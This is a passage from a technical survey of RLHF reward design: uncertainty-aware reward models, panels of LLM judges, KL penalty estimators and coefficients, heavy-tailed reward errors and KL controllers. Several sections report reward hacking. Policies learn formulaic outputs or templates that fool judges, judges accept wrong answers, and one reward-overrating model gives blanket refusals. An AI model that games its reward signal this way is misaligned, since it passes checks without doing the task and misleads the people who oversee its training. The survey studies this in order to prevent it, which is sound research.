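*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several of these methods under the same conditions and finds that none is consistently best. It tests small neural-network heads on a frozen backbone, adapters, dropout (which switches off random features to produce varied scores) and a Bayesian linear head. The Bayesian head resembles the uncertainty formula but builds its matrix from the differences between paired responses, which avoids the problem with politeness. The backbones were Qwen3 models with 0.6B to 32B parameters, though adapters and dropout required too much compute to test above 4B.

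Each method gave a range of plausible scores for every response. The main measure rewarded correct predictions in which the two responses' ranges did not overlap, and penalised confident mistakes. The choice and size of the starting model mattered most. Methods that froze this model did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, here on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose starting model, adapters and dropout did better than the frozen methods because they could change the model's features. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the small neural-network heads on one training dataset.

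These tests used fixed pairs of responses, so they don't show which method would work best during training, when a policy can learn to exploit errors in the reward. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with Banerjee and Gopalan's variance-weighted KL penalty, using ten reward models built on a 2B Gemma model. Policies trained with the variance-weighted penalty varied less in quality from run to run, as measured by another reward model.

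An uncertainty estimate can also save money by showing when to pay for a better judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model for most scoring and send uncertain cases to a slower language-model judge. If the judge costs 50 times as much as the reward model and scores 10% of the responses, the average cost is six times that of the reward model alone, compared with 50 times if the judge scored every response. However, the judge never receives the responses that the reward model confidently overrates, which a policy can exploit most easily.

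## Do panels of language-model judges work as a training reward?

A language-model judge needs no preference data or training, so a developer can build an ensemble, often called a panel, by sampling one model several times, varying its prompt or adding other companies' models. Researchers have tested many panels on fixed sets of responses but have trained few policies against them, and a panel that grades better does not always produce a better policy.

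### From a critique to a reward

In a common set-up, the judge reads the user's prompt, the policy's response and one item from a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. It writes a short critique and then decides whether the response meets the criterion. Only the verdicts count towards the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, combine them with the formula

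r(x, y) = Σ w_k z_k / Σ max(w_k, 0)

where z_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight. Undesirable features have negative weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for recommending urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and −2 for inventing a statistic. A response that recommends urgent care, misses the cause and invents a statistic earns (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375.

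A judge can also supply a reward without generating any text. The training code prompts the judge with a question such as "Is the answer correct?" and uses the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the reward. This gives a finer scale than a yes-or-no verdict and avoids the randomness of sampling.

### Where the noise comes from

Judges that write critiques usually sample their text at random, so the same response can pass on one call and fail on the next. GRPO can magnify this noise. Suppose eight responses are equally good and the judge passes each with probability 0.8. In 83% of such groups at least one verdict differs from the rest, and GRPO then favours some responses over others even though they are equally good. If each response gets the majority verdict of five calls, this happens in only 38% of groups. Averaging the five verdicts instead helps when the responses differ in quality, because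 it reduces the noise relative to the real differences. It doesn't help when the responses are equally good, because their averages almost always differ a little and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges these differences.

Judges that compare two responses can also favour one position. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards the response labelled A, despite a prompt that warned against this bias. Asking twice, with the order swapped, cancels a constant preference for one position but doubles the number of calls. Judges that grade one response at a time avoid this problem, but the order of the criteria can still affect their grades. When Zhang, Li and colleagues had a 3B judge check a whole rubric in one call, it became more lenient, especially on criteria early and midway through the list.

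The choice of judge model may matter less than expected. In *QUBRIC* (2026), policies trained against a 32B judge, a 235B judge and a Claude Sonnet model were about equally good. But the Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, so more of that policy's outputs hit the length limit.

### What can each kind of panel average out?

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the gold reward plus a bias and random noise. For panels, it helps to divide the bias further. Let C be the variance of the error that all models share, M the variance specific to each model, P the variance specific to a model's reading of one prompt, and S the variance of a single call. If these parts are independent, a panel of m models, with p prompts per model and s calls per prompt, has a mean error with variance

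C + M/m + P/(mp) + S/(mps)

The table gives an example with C, M and S at 0.3 and P at 0.1. These values are only illustrative.

| Panel | Variance of the mean error |
|---|---|
| One call | 1.00 |
| One model, one prompt, eight calls | 0.74 |
| One model, eight prompts, one call each | 0.65 |
| Eight models, one call each | 0.39 |
| Unlimited models | 0.30 |

Calling the same judge repeatedly reduces only the sampling noise. DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) repeatedly sampled a 27B judge that writes its own grading principles and a critique before scoring. Summing the scores from 32 samples raised the judge's average result on reward-model benchmarks from 69.9 to 71.0, and using a second model to filter out poor critiques raised it to 72.8. The principles could differ between samples, so the method also averaged over some differences in how the judge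 approached the task.

Using several prompts or principles can also cancel errors caused by the wording of any one. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two responses according to a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. They trained a reward model on these choices and reported that it behaved more robustly than one based on a single principle. In a separate test of the model's judgement, averaging five sampled chains of reasoning helped only slightly. Varying the prompt can't remove a bias that appears under every wording, such as a preference for long answers.

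Only a panel of different models reduces the error specific to each model. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that three smaller models from different companies judged better than a single large one, at less than a seventh of the cost. Kohli points out that this work compared panels with the average individual judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. Even a varied panel keeps the shared error C, which includes any flaw in the rubric if every judge grades from the same one.

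### How alike are different models' verdicts?

Kohli tested nine judges on whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or sampling at a higher temperature left the correlation between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Judges that write critiques may have the same problem, although critiquing a long response is a different task.

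Kohli also had the panel choose between pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test for reward models. The correlation was 0.44, and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member. Weighting the judges by accuracy didn't help there, and neither did a statistical method that estimates each judge's pattern of errors.

Using models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44 on the sentence task, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies, and dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where adding a new family contributed much more than adding a prompt, and the panel beat every individual judge. The value of a mixed panel seems to depend on the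 task and on which models are in it.

### Better judging doesn't always mean better training

Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of judges and the quality of policies trained against them. They trained 1.5B and 1.7B policies with GRPO on medical and science questions, using a 3B or 20B judge, and had a 120B model grade the results. Three stronger models voted on the reference labels used to measure the judges' accuracy.

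With the 20B judge, grades from 0 to 10 were less accurate than yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. A likely reason is that finer grades produce fewer ties. If all eight responses in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Averaging five yes-or-no verdicts gives six possible scores instead of two, so a panel might improve training in the same way, even if it is no more accurate than one judge.

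The order of the verdict and critique also mattered. Policies did best in 12 of 16 settings when the judge gave its verdict first. With the 3B judge and the 1.5B policy, this order raised the score on science questions from 0.302 to 0.346. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it. A critique written after the verdict can't affect that verdict, and in this case training with a judge that wrote no critique gave almost the same score, 0.340. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a weak judge's critique out of the decision. Many of the other differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

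### The Meta-Evaluation experiment

Rentschler and Roberts ran the clearest test of a panel under long training in January 2026. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote six solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The judge was given the problem, the solution and the extracted final answer, and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes", so the judge wrote no critique. The advantage was the reward minus the mean reward of the six solutions, without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation.

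When the policy judged its own solutions, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely following that of a policy trained on the true answers. After much more training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or including the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then tried a panel of four judges, hoping that their weaknesses would differ. The panel consisted of the policy, whose weights kept changing, and frozen versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and the 12B Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities. It was noticeably smoother than the single judge's reward, but accuracy again rose and then fell while the reward continued to climb. The policy had learned templates that most of the judges scored highly. The paper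 plots the decline in accuracy but doesn't give the final figure.

A stricter aggregation rule might not have prevented this, because averaging log-probabilities is already fairly strict. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average log-probability is −1.23, the same as if all four had given it 0.29, whereas the plain average of the probabilities is 0.68. One judge that gives "Yes" a very low probability can therefore sharply lower the reward even when the others approve, so the policy gains little by fooling only some of them.

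The panel's weaknesses limit how far the result applies. Its members were small, and one of them was the policy itself. Using SmolLM3 as the only judge had already led to declining accuracy in an earlier run. Stronger judges might have remained reliable for longer. The training loss also had no KL penalty, although *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that adding one did not improve its own policies.

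Showing a single judge the correct answer to 1% of the problems did more to prevent the collapse than adding three judges. The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. A judge that gives wrong solutions a 0.99 probability of being correct assigns them a reward of −0.01, almost the same as for correct ones. When shown the correct answer, it might give them a probability of 0.001 and a reward of −6.9. The few problems with known answers can then produce much larger advantages than the rest.

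### Other training comparisons

Few other experiments compare a panel with a single judge in training, and their results are mixed. *EvoLM* (2026), which trains a policy together with the rubrics for grading it, tried five ways of combining five judges with 1B to 4B parameters. The resulting policies scored between 66.2% and 67.7%, while the policy trained with one judge scored 69.3%. The best of the five methods penalised disagreement between judges. *EvoLM* attributes the panels' lower scores to the judges using their scales differently, so that averaging blurred the ranking of responses. However, the rubrics changed along with the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the panel's effect on the policy. The evaluation also relied on one of the five judges, which could favour a policy trained on that judge alone.

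Liu and colleagues use a filter that ignores the responses on which the judges disagree most. They warn that it could discard cases in which one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the others miss. They also advise developers to audit the trained policies separately for biases that the judges share.

The evidence for repeated sampling is more encouraging but less clear. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agent to operate mobile phones. Its developers replaced one overall verdict with a list of specific checks, all of which had to pass, and judged each attempt five times. The agent's success rate rose from 72.52% to 77.42%. The developers made both changes together, so the five verdicts may account for only a small part of the gain.

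Varying the criteria during training can help without extra calls to the judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random part of the rubric at each step and use the same remaining criteria for every response in a group, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. They trained 8B policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and evaluated them with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Late in training, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical ones.

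The method slowed over-optimisation but did not stop it. On the science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peak scores were also close, at 69.8 and 67.5. Dropping criteria at random barely changes the policy's average reward, so a response that exploits the judge's errors on most criteria still gets a high reward. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, so that a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion could not keep rewarding the same trick, and this improved the stronger judge's scores further.

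### Several judges or one better judge?

The money for a panel could instead pay for a stronger judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on GSM8K against single judges, with no KL penalty. The table shows the results for a 1.5B policy after 150 steps, measured on 200 new problems.

| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
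| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Llama 3.2 judge, 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Known answers | not applicable | 61% → 65% |

Larger Qwen judges were harder to fool, but even the 7B judge came to accept more answers during training without the policy becoming more accurate. It accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. When a 0.5B policy trained against 7B and 8B judges from three families, the share of wrong answers that they accepted levelled off at 47% for Qwen, 76% for Llama and 89% for OLMo. A panel might benefit from such differences, but its weaker members could also reduce the influence of the best one. Wang did not train against panels.

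Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar advantage for stronger judges on open-ended questions. They trained 7B policies with rewards from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked these judges' verdicts at regular checkpoints but did not supply the reward. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met early in training, and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

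GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors, but the two judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the response never stated, and mistook a related topic for the required point. This suggests judges on a panel might share many of these errors, although two judges can make the same kind of mistake on different responses.

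Training against the stronger judge did not guarantee better responses overall. Capable judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but those without it preferred the initial model. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A panel grading from the same rubric could agree on every criterion and still reward this decline.

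## What does the KL coefficient do, and how large should it be?

The KL coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model. At β = 0.02, one extra point of reward offsets 50 nats of drift, while at β = 0.2 it offsets only 5. The effect of a given β also depends on how the training code estimates the drift and where it applies the penalty.

### Estimating drift from sampled tokens

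The exact KL divergence averages over every response the policy could generate, so training code estimates it from sampled responses. For each token, the code subtracts the log of the reference model's probability from the log of the policy's. Summing these differences gives the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual PPO set-up, in which the reward model's score is added at the end of the response, while part of the KL penalty is applied at each token.

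Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and the reference model gives them 0.25, 0.6 and 0.4. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0.41 and −0.69, which add up to 0.41 nats. If the response scores 1 and β = 0.1, the three tokens receive rewards of −0.07, −0.04 and 1.07. The last token's reward is slightly higher than the score because the policy gives that token a lower probability than the reference model does.

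The log-ratio is the simplest of three common estimators. Writing δ for the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, they are

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½(log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

The table compares them for a single choice between two tokens. The policy picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.193 nats.

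| Estimator | If A is sampled | If B is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

k1 can be negative even though a KL divergence can't, because k1 is computed from one sample rather than the average. A policy that makes some tokens more likely than the reference model does must make others less likely, and k1 is negative whenever the policy samples one of the less likely tokens. A small batch can therefore have a negative KL estimate even when the code has no bug.

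The estimator k3 is never negative, since log δ is at most δ − 1. It has the same average as k1 because the extra term, δ − 1, averages zero over the policy's samples, provided the policy can still produce everything the reference model can. In this example it also varies much less. That advantage can disappear when the policy becomes much narrower than the reference model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, drew 10,000 samples from a narrow normal distribution to estimate its divergence from a wide one. The true value was 1.134 nats. Over four runs, k1 gave between 1.126 and 1.135, while k3 gave between 0.66 and 0.98. Part of the k3 average comes from very large values so rare that 10,000 draws can miss them. The same problem occurs in language models with tokens that the policy now rarely produces. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001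 and the reference model gives it 0.5, k3 is about 493 when that token is sampled.

### Inside the reward or as a separate loss

PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and treats it as a fixed number, like the score. GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term and differentiates through it. The two can give different gradients because a change in the policy affects the average penalty in two ways: it changes how often each response is sampled, and it changes the penalty on each response. The gradient includes only the first effect when the penalty is in the reward, and only the second when the penalty is a separate loss term.

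For k1 the second effect averages zero, so putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient:

∇KL = E[log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π]

Here ∇log π is the direction that makes the sampled response more likely. Every version of the penalty multiplies this direction by a coefficient, and training lowers the probability of responses with high coefficients relative to those with low ones. Adding a constant to all the coefficients makes no difference on average, because the probabilities sum to 1. The table gives the coefficients for the two tokens above. A correct penalty should make A less likely and B more likely.

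| Version | Coefficient | Token A | Token B | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | log(π/π_ref) | 0.47 | −0.92 | Correct |
| k2 as a loss | log(π/π_ref) | 0.47 | −0.92 | Correct |
| k3 as a loss | 1 − π_ref/π | 0.38 | −1.50 | Right direction, wrong size |
| k1 as a loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| k3 in the reward | k3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | Wrong direction |

An estimator can therefore measure the KL divergence accurately and still be useless as a penalty. When k1 is used as a loss, it adds only noise, and its gradient doesn't involve the reference model. In the reward, k3 penalises B more than A, so training makes B even rarer, although the policy already produces it too seldom. Using k1 in the reward can make B more common again because k1 can be negative.

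GRPO popularized using k3 as a loss, which matches the correct gradient only when the policy and the reference model are close. The coefficient in k3's gradient can never exceed 1, whereas the correct one has no upper limit. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the correct coefficient is 6.8 and k3's is just under 1. So k3 under-restrains the policy most on text that the reference model would rarely write. Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward or k2 as a loss, although their proof that the two are equivalent treats the whole response as a single choice.

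*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested four versions of the penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β. With k1 as a loss, some runs were unstable and the rest resembled runs without a penalty. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 as a loss, and k1 in the reward gave better final models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for the Qwen model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. These comparisons used the same β but did not match the models' distance from the reference model, so some of the advantage may reflect a difference in the strength of the penalty.

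A further error arises when the policy has changed since it generated the responses, such as when training reuses a batch for several updates. Each sample then needs a weight equal to its current probability divided by its probability when sampled. For example, if a token's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, its penalty should be multiplied by 1.5. PPO applies this ratio to the whole reward, including the penalty, before clipping. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's separate KL term omits this ratio, so the gradient no longer matches the intended objective.

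### What happened when developers varied β

Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings of InstructGPT were best with β at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. OpenAI's earlier *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used 0.02 for most runs. The team chose β in what they call an ad hoc way, to get a KL divergence within a range they considered reasonable.

*SuperHF* (2023) found its best value ten times higher. It varied only β and averaged the reward over the last 50 batches of each run:

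| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

The paper attributes the low rewards at small β to unstable training. The other settings came from its best RLHF run, and reusing them may have favoured values of β near the one in that run. The peak at 0.2 is less certain than the jump between 0.1 and 0.2, since the rewards from 0.25 to 0.4 fall and then rise again with no clear trend.

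The same paper shows what can happen without a penalty. A model trained with the paper's alternative to RLHF and a KL coefficient of zero told a user who asked how ice cream machines work that they had violated community standards. It gave nearly the same reply to almost every question meant to provoke a harmful answer, which suggests that the reward model had overrated this kind of refusal.

If the KL coefficient β is too large, training has little effect on the policy. In *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* (2023), performance on two explanation tasks peaked at β = 0.3, and with β near 1.0 the policy was almost identical to the supervised model it started from.

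The best value also depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that with a 13B-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank. With a 70B reward model, performance held up much better at small values and reached a higher level at a smaller β. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models delay over-optimisation. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary reward model needed the KL penalty, while those trained on a deliberately pessimistic one did better without it.

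Even with one reward model, the best β can depend on the test. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the lowest β gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, but reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder against them raised the scores GPT-4 gave. Tuning β on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have made it too low for a general-purpose model.

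### Why a good value in one set-up can be wrong in another

The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, so if every reward is multiplied by ten, β must also be ten times larger to keep the same optimal policy. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients of 5, 50 and 500 because its reward, a negative mean squared error, was large. The tenfold difference between the coefficients in InstructGPT and *SuperHF* could also be due, at least in part, to the scales of their reward models.

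Where the penalty is applied also matters, because of how the algorithms normalise rewards. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalising, both are scaled by the same factor. GRPO divides only the rewards by their standard deviation within the group, s, and leaves the separate KL loss alone, so multiplying all rewards by ten wouldn't change the balance between them. That balance is the same as with unnormalised rewards and a coefficient of sβ. With β = 0.05, a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 gets an effective coefficient of 0.005, and a group with a standard deviation of 1 gets 0.05. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original rewards, on prompts where the responses score about the same.

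Length has a similar effect when the penalty is summed over tokens and the response gets a single score. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token answer and 100 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. At β = 0.05, the penalties are 0.15 and 5. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the second penalty is five times the most the policy can gain. A coefficient that works for short chat replies could therefore prevent a reasoning model from learning much.

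Experiments on reasoning tend to favour small values. In both stable versions tested by Shah and colleagues, performance rose as β fell towards 0.05. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained 1.5B and 7B policies on mathematics with GRPO. Without a penalty, the 7B policy's average mathematics score rose from 19.0 to 41.4. With β = 0.5, it rose only to 29.6 with k2 as a loss and 31.4 with k3. The k2 loss gives the correct gradient and its runs were steadier, but it scored lower than k3 because it held the policy closer to the reference model.

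### Who still uses a penalty?

The choice of KL coefficient now depends largely on where the reward comes from. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that developers have mostly returned to a small, constant β, and that many recipes for training on checkable answers omit the KL term. Rewards based on checkable answers are much harder to over-optimise than a reward model, so the penalty is less necessary.

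Several developers of large open-weight models have dropped the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the team behind GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. The DAPO algorithm for reasoning also omits the penalty. In an OLMo-2-7B run with GRPO and β = 0, which Lambert presents as healthy, the reward rose over about a million episodes while the KL divergence rose and then levelled off unevenly. Nemotron-Cascade went further by setting β to zero with a learned reward model, though a very large one.

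Other developers keep the KL penalty. Open-instruct, the training library behind that OLMo run, currently defaults to a β of 0.05 and applies the penalty as a loss. ProRL, a recipe for very long reasoning runs, also keeps a penalty but periodically resets the reference model so that the policy can keep changing. DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO with k3 as a loss, which helped popularize that version.

In some settings, training is less stable without the penalty. For TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and others found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0. Shah and colleagues found a clearer benefit from the penalty in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from responses generated by versions of itself that are several updates old. With Qwen3-4B and an arithmetic puzzle, runs without a penalty became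 unstable, while k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss kept training stable at β = 0.005.

Lambert argues that for agents the more urgent problem is the gap between the model being trained and the copy that generates its responses. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token because they run on different software or the copy is out of date. In TMax, instability grew when tasks took more than 10 turns and was absent when they took fewer than 5. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi ignores tokens whose two probabilities differ too much. This limits drift between the model and its copy, but not how far the policy eventually moves from its starting point.

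Even without a penalty, a policy may not move far from the original model. Lambert cites research showing that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the original model, even when more distant ones would earn the same reward. This may be one reason many training runs on checkable tasks work without a KL term. This tendency is less reassuring with a learned reward model, where a distant response may score higher only because of an error in the reward model.

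### When reward errors have heavy tails

The KL penalty is supposed to discourage the policy from exploiting errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail if extreme errors are common enough. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. When U is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

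The proof constructs such a policy by making responses with rewards above some threshold t more likely, until their total probability is c/t. Because each of these responses has a reward above t, together they add about c or more to the average reward. The table shows the policy's KL divergence from the reference model for c = 1. In the heavy-tailed case, the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. In the other case, its rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The average reward rises by between 1.0 and 1.5 points in every row.

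| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 5 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 50 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 5,000 nats |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by producing increasingly rare responses with increasingly extreme rewards. If true quality is light-tailed, those extreme rewards come almost entirely from errors, so the policy's responses are on average no better than the reference model's. No positive β rules out such a policy, because its reward can be arbitrarily high while its KL penalty stays near zero.

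The theorem needs no assumption about how error and quality are related. It also fits language models, since the reward depends only on the finished text. But it shows only that bad policies with high rewards exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case quality might improve as well. Strictly speaking, a model with a limited response length can give only finitely many responses, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed. The argument would still matter in practice if the rewards followed a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

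They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without bound as β approaches zero. This result depends on independence. Suppose the scores are exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores gives average quality no better than at the start, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed, so they suspect that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed.

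Those tests covered two reward models, with 1.4B and 7B parameters. The 7B model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, but were harder to classify on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was a very poor exploit, because using it in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Also, a light-tailed score suggests but doesn't prove that its error is light-tailed.

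More recent work suggests that the tail can become heavier when a policy is trained to find exploits. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They trained a 1.7B policy to attack an 8B reward model, which received the policy's token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. The attacked model's score kept rising with KL divergence, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Exploits are much easier to find in this set-up than in ordinary RLHF, so the experiment shows that the danger is possible but not how common it is.

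In another experiment, they created heavy tails on purpose by raising a 0.5B reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but makes the extremes far larger. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the score from a stronger reward model again rose and then collapsed. Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence largely prevented the collapse. For order 2, this divergence is

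log E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

with the average taken over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, whereas this takes the logarithm of the average, so a few enormous ratios count for much more. In the heavy-tailed example above, the Rényi divergence is about 4.6 nats at t = 100 and 9.2 nats at t = 10,000, so rarer exploits cost more instead of less. It is never smaller than the KL divergence, however. Using β = 1 for both therefore gave the Rényi runs a stronger penalty, which may account for some of their stability.

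Limiting the reward is a simpler safeguard. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out this failure, and a pass-or-fail reward for a checkable answer is already bounded. Clipping a reward model's scores would have the same effect, but it would also remove any real differences in quality above the limit. Adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at a target would not solve the problem, because a policy's rare exploits can become more extreme without increasing the KL divergence.

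## How can the coefficient adjust itself during training?

With a KL controller, the developer sets a target KL divergence, which specifies how far the policy should drift, instead of choosing β. The training code measures the actual divergence during training, raising β when the divergence is above the target and lowering β when it is below. If every reward doubled, β would also have to double to keep the same divergence, but the developer could leave the target unchanged.

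### Doubling and halving

The paper that introduced PPO already contained such a rule. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, argued that it is hard to find one β that works across different problems, or even throughout a single run, because the problem changes as the policy learns. Their rule compares the KL divergence of each policy update with a target d:

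- If the divergence is below d/1.5, halve β.
- If the divergence is above 1.5d, double β.

With a target of 0.01 nats, β stays the same as long as the divergence is between about 0.007 and 0.015. Schulman and colleagues chose 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb, and found that neither these numbers nor the starting value of β mattered much, because the rule corrects β quickly.

This rule measures KL divergence from the policy just before the update, whereas the penalty in RLHF measures it from the reference model. The rule therefore limits the size of each step but not the total drift. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance the policy moves, so ten equal steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction take the policy about 1 nat from where it began.

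### A target for total drift

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to drift from the starting model. They were training a 774M-parameter GPT-2 model, and runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β to reach a chosen divergence:

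e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + K · e), with K = 0.1

The controller was meant to make comparisons fair, not to improve the responses. Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 6 nats when training the model to write descriptively and 10 nats when training it to write cheerfully. They kept β constant for summarisation.

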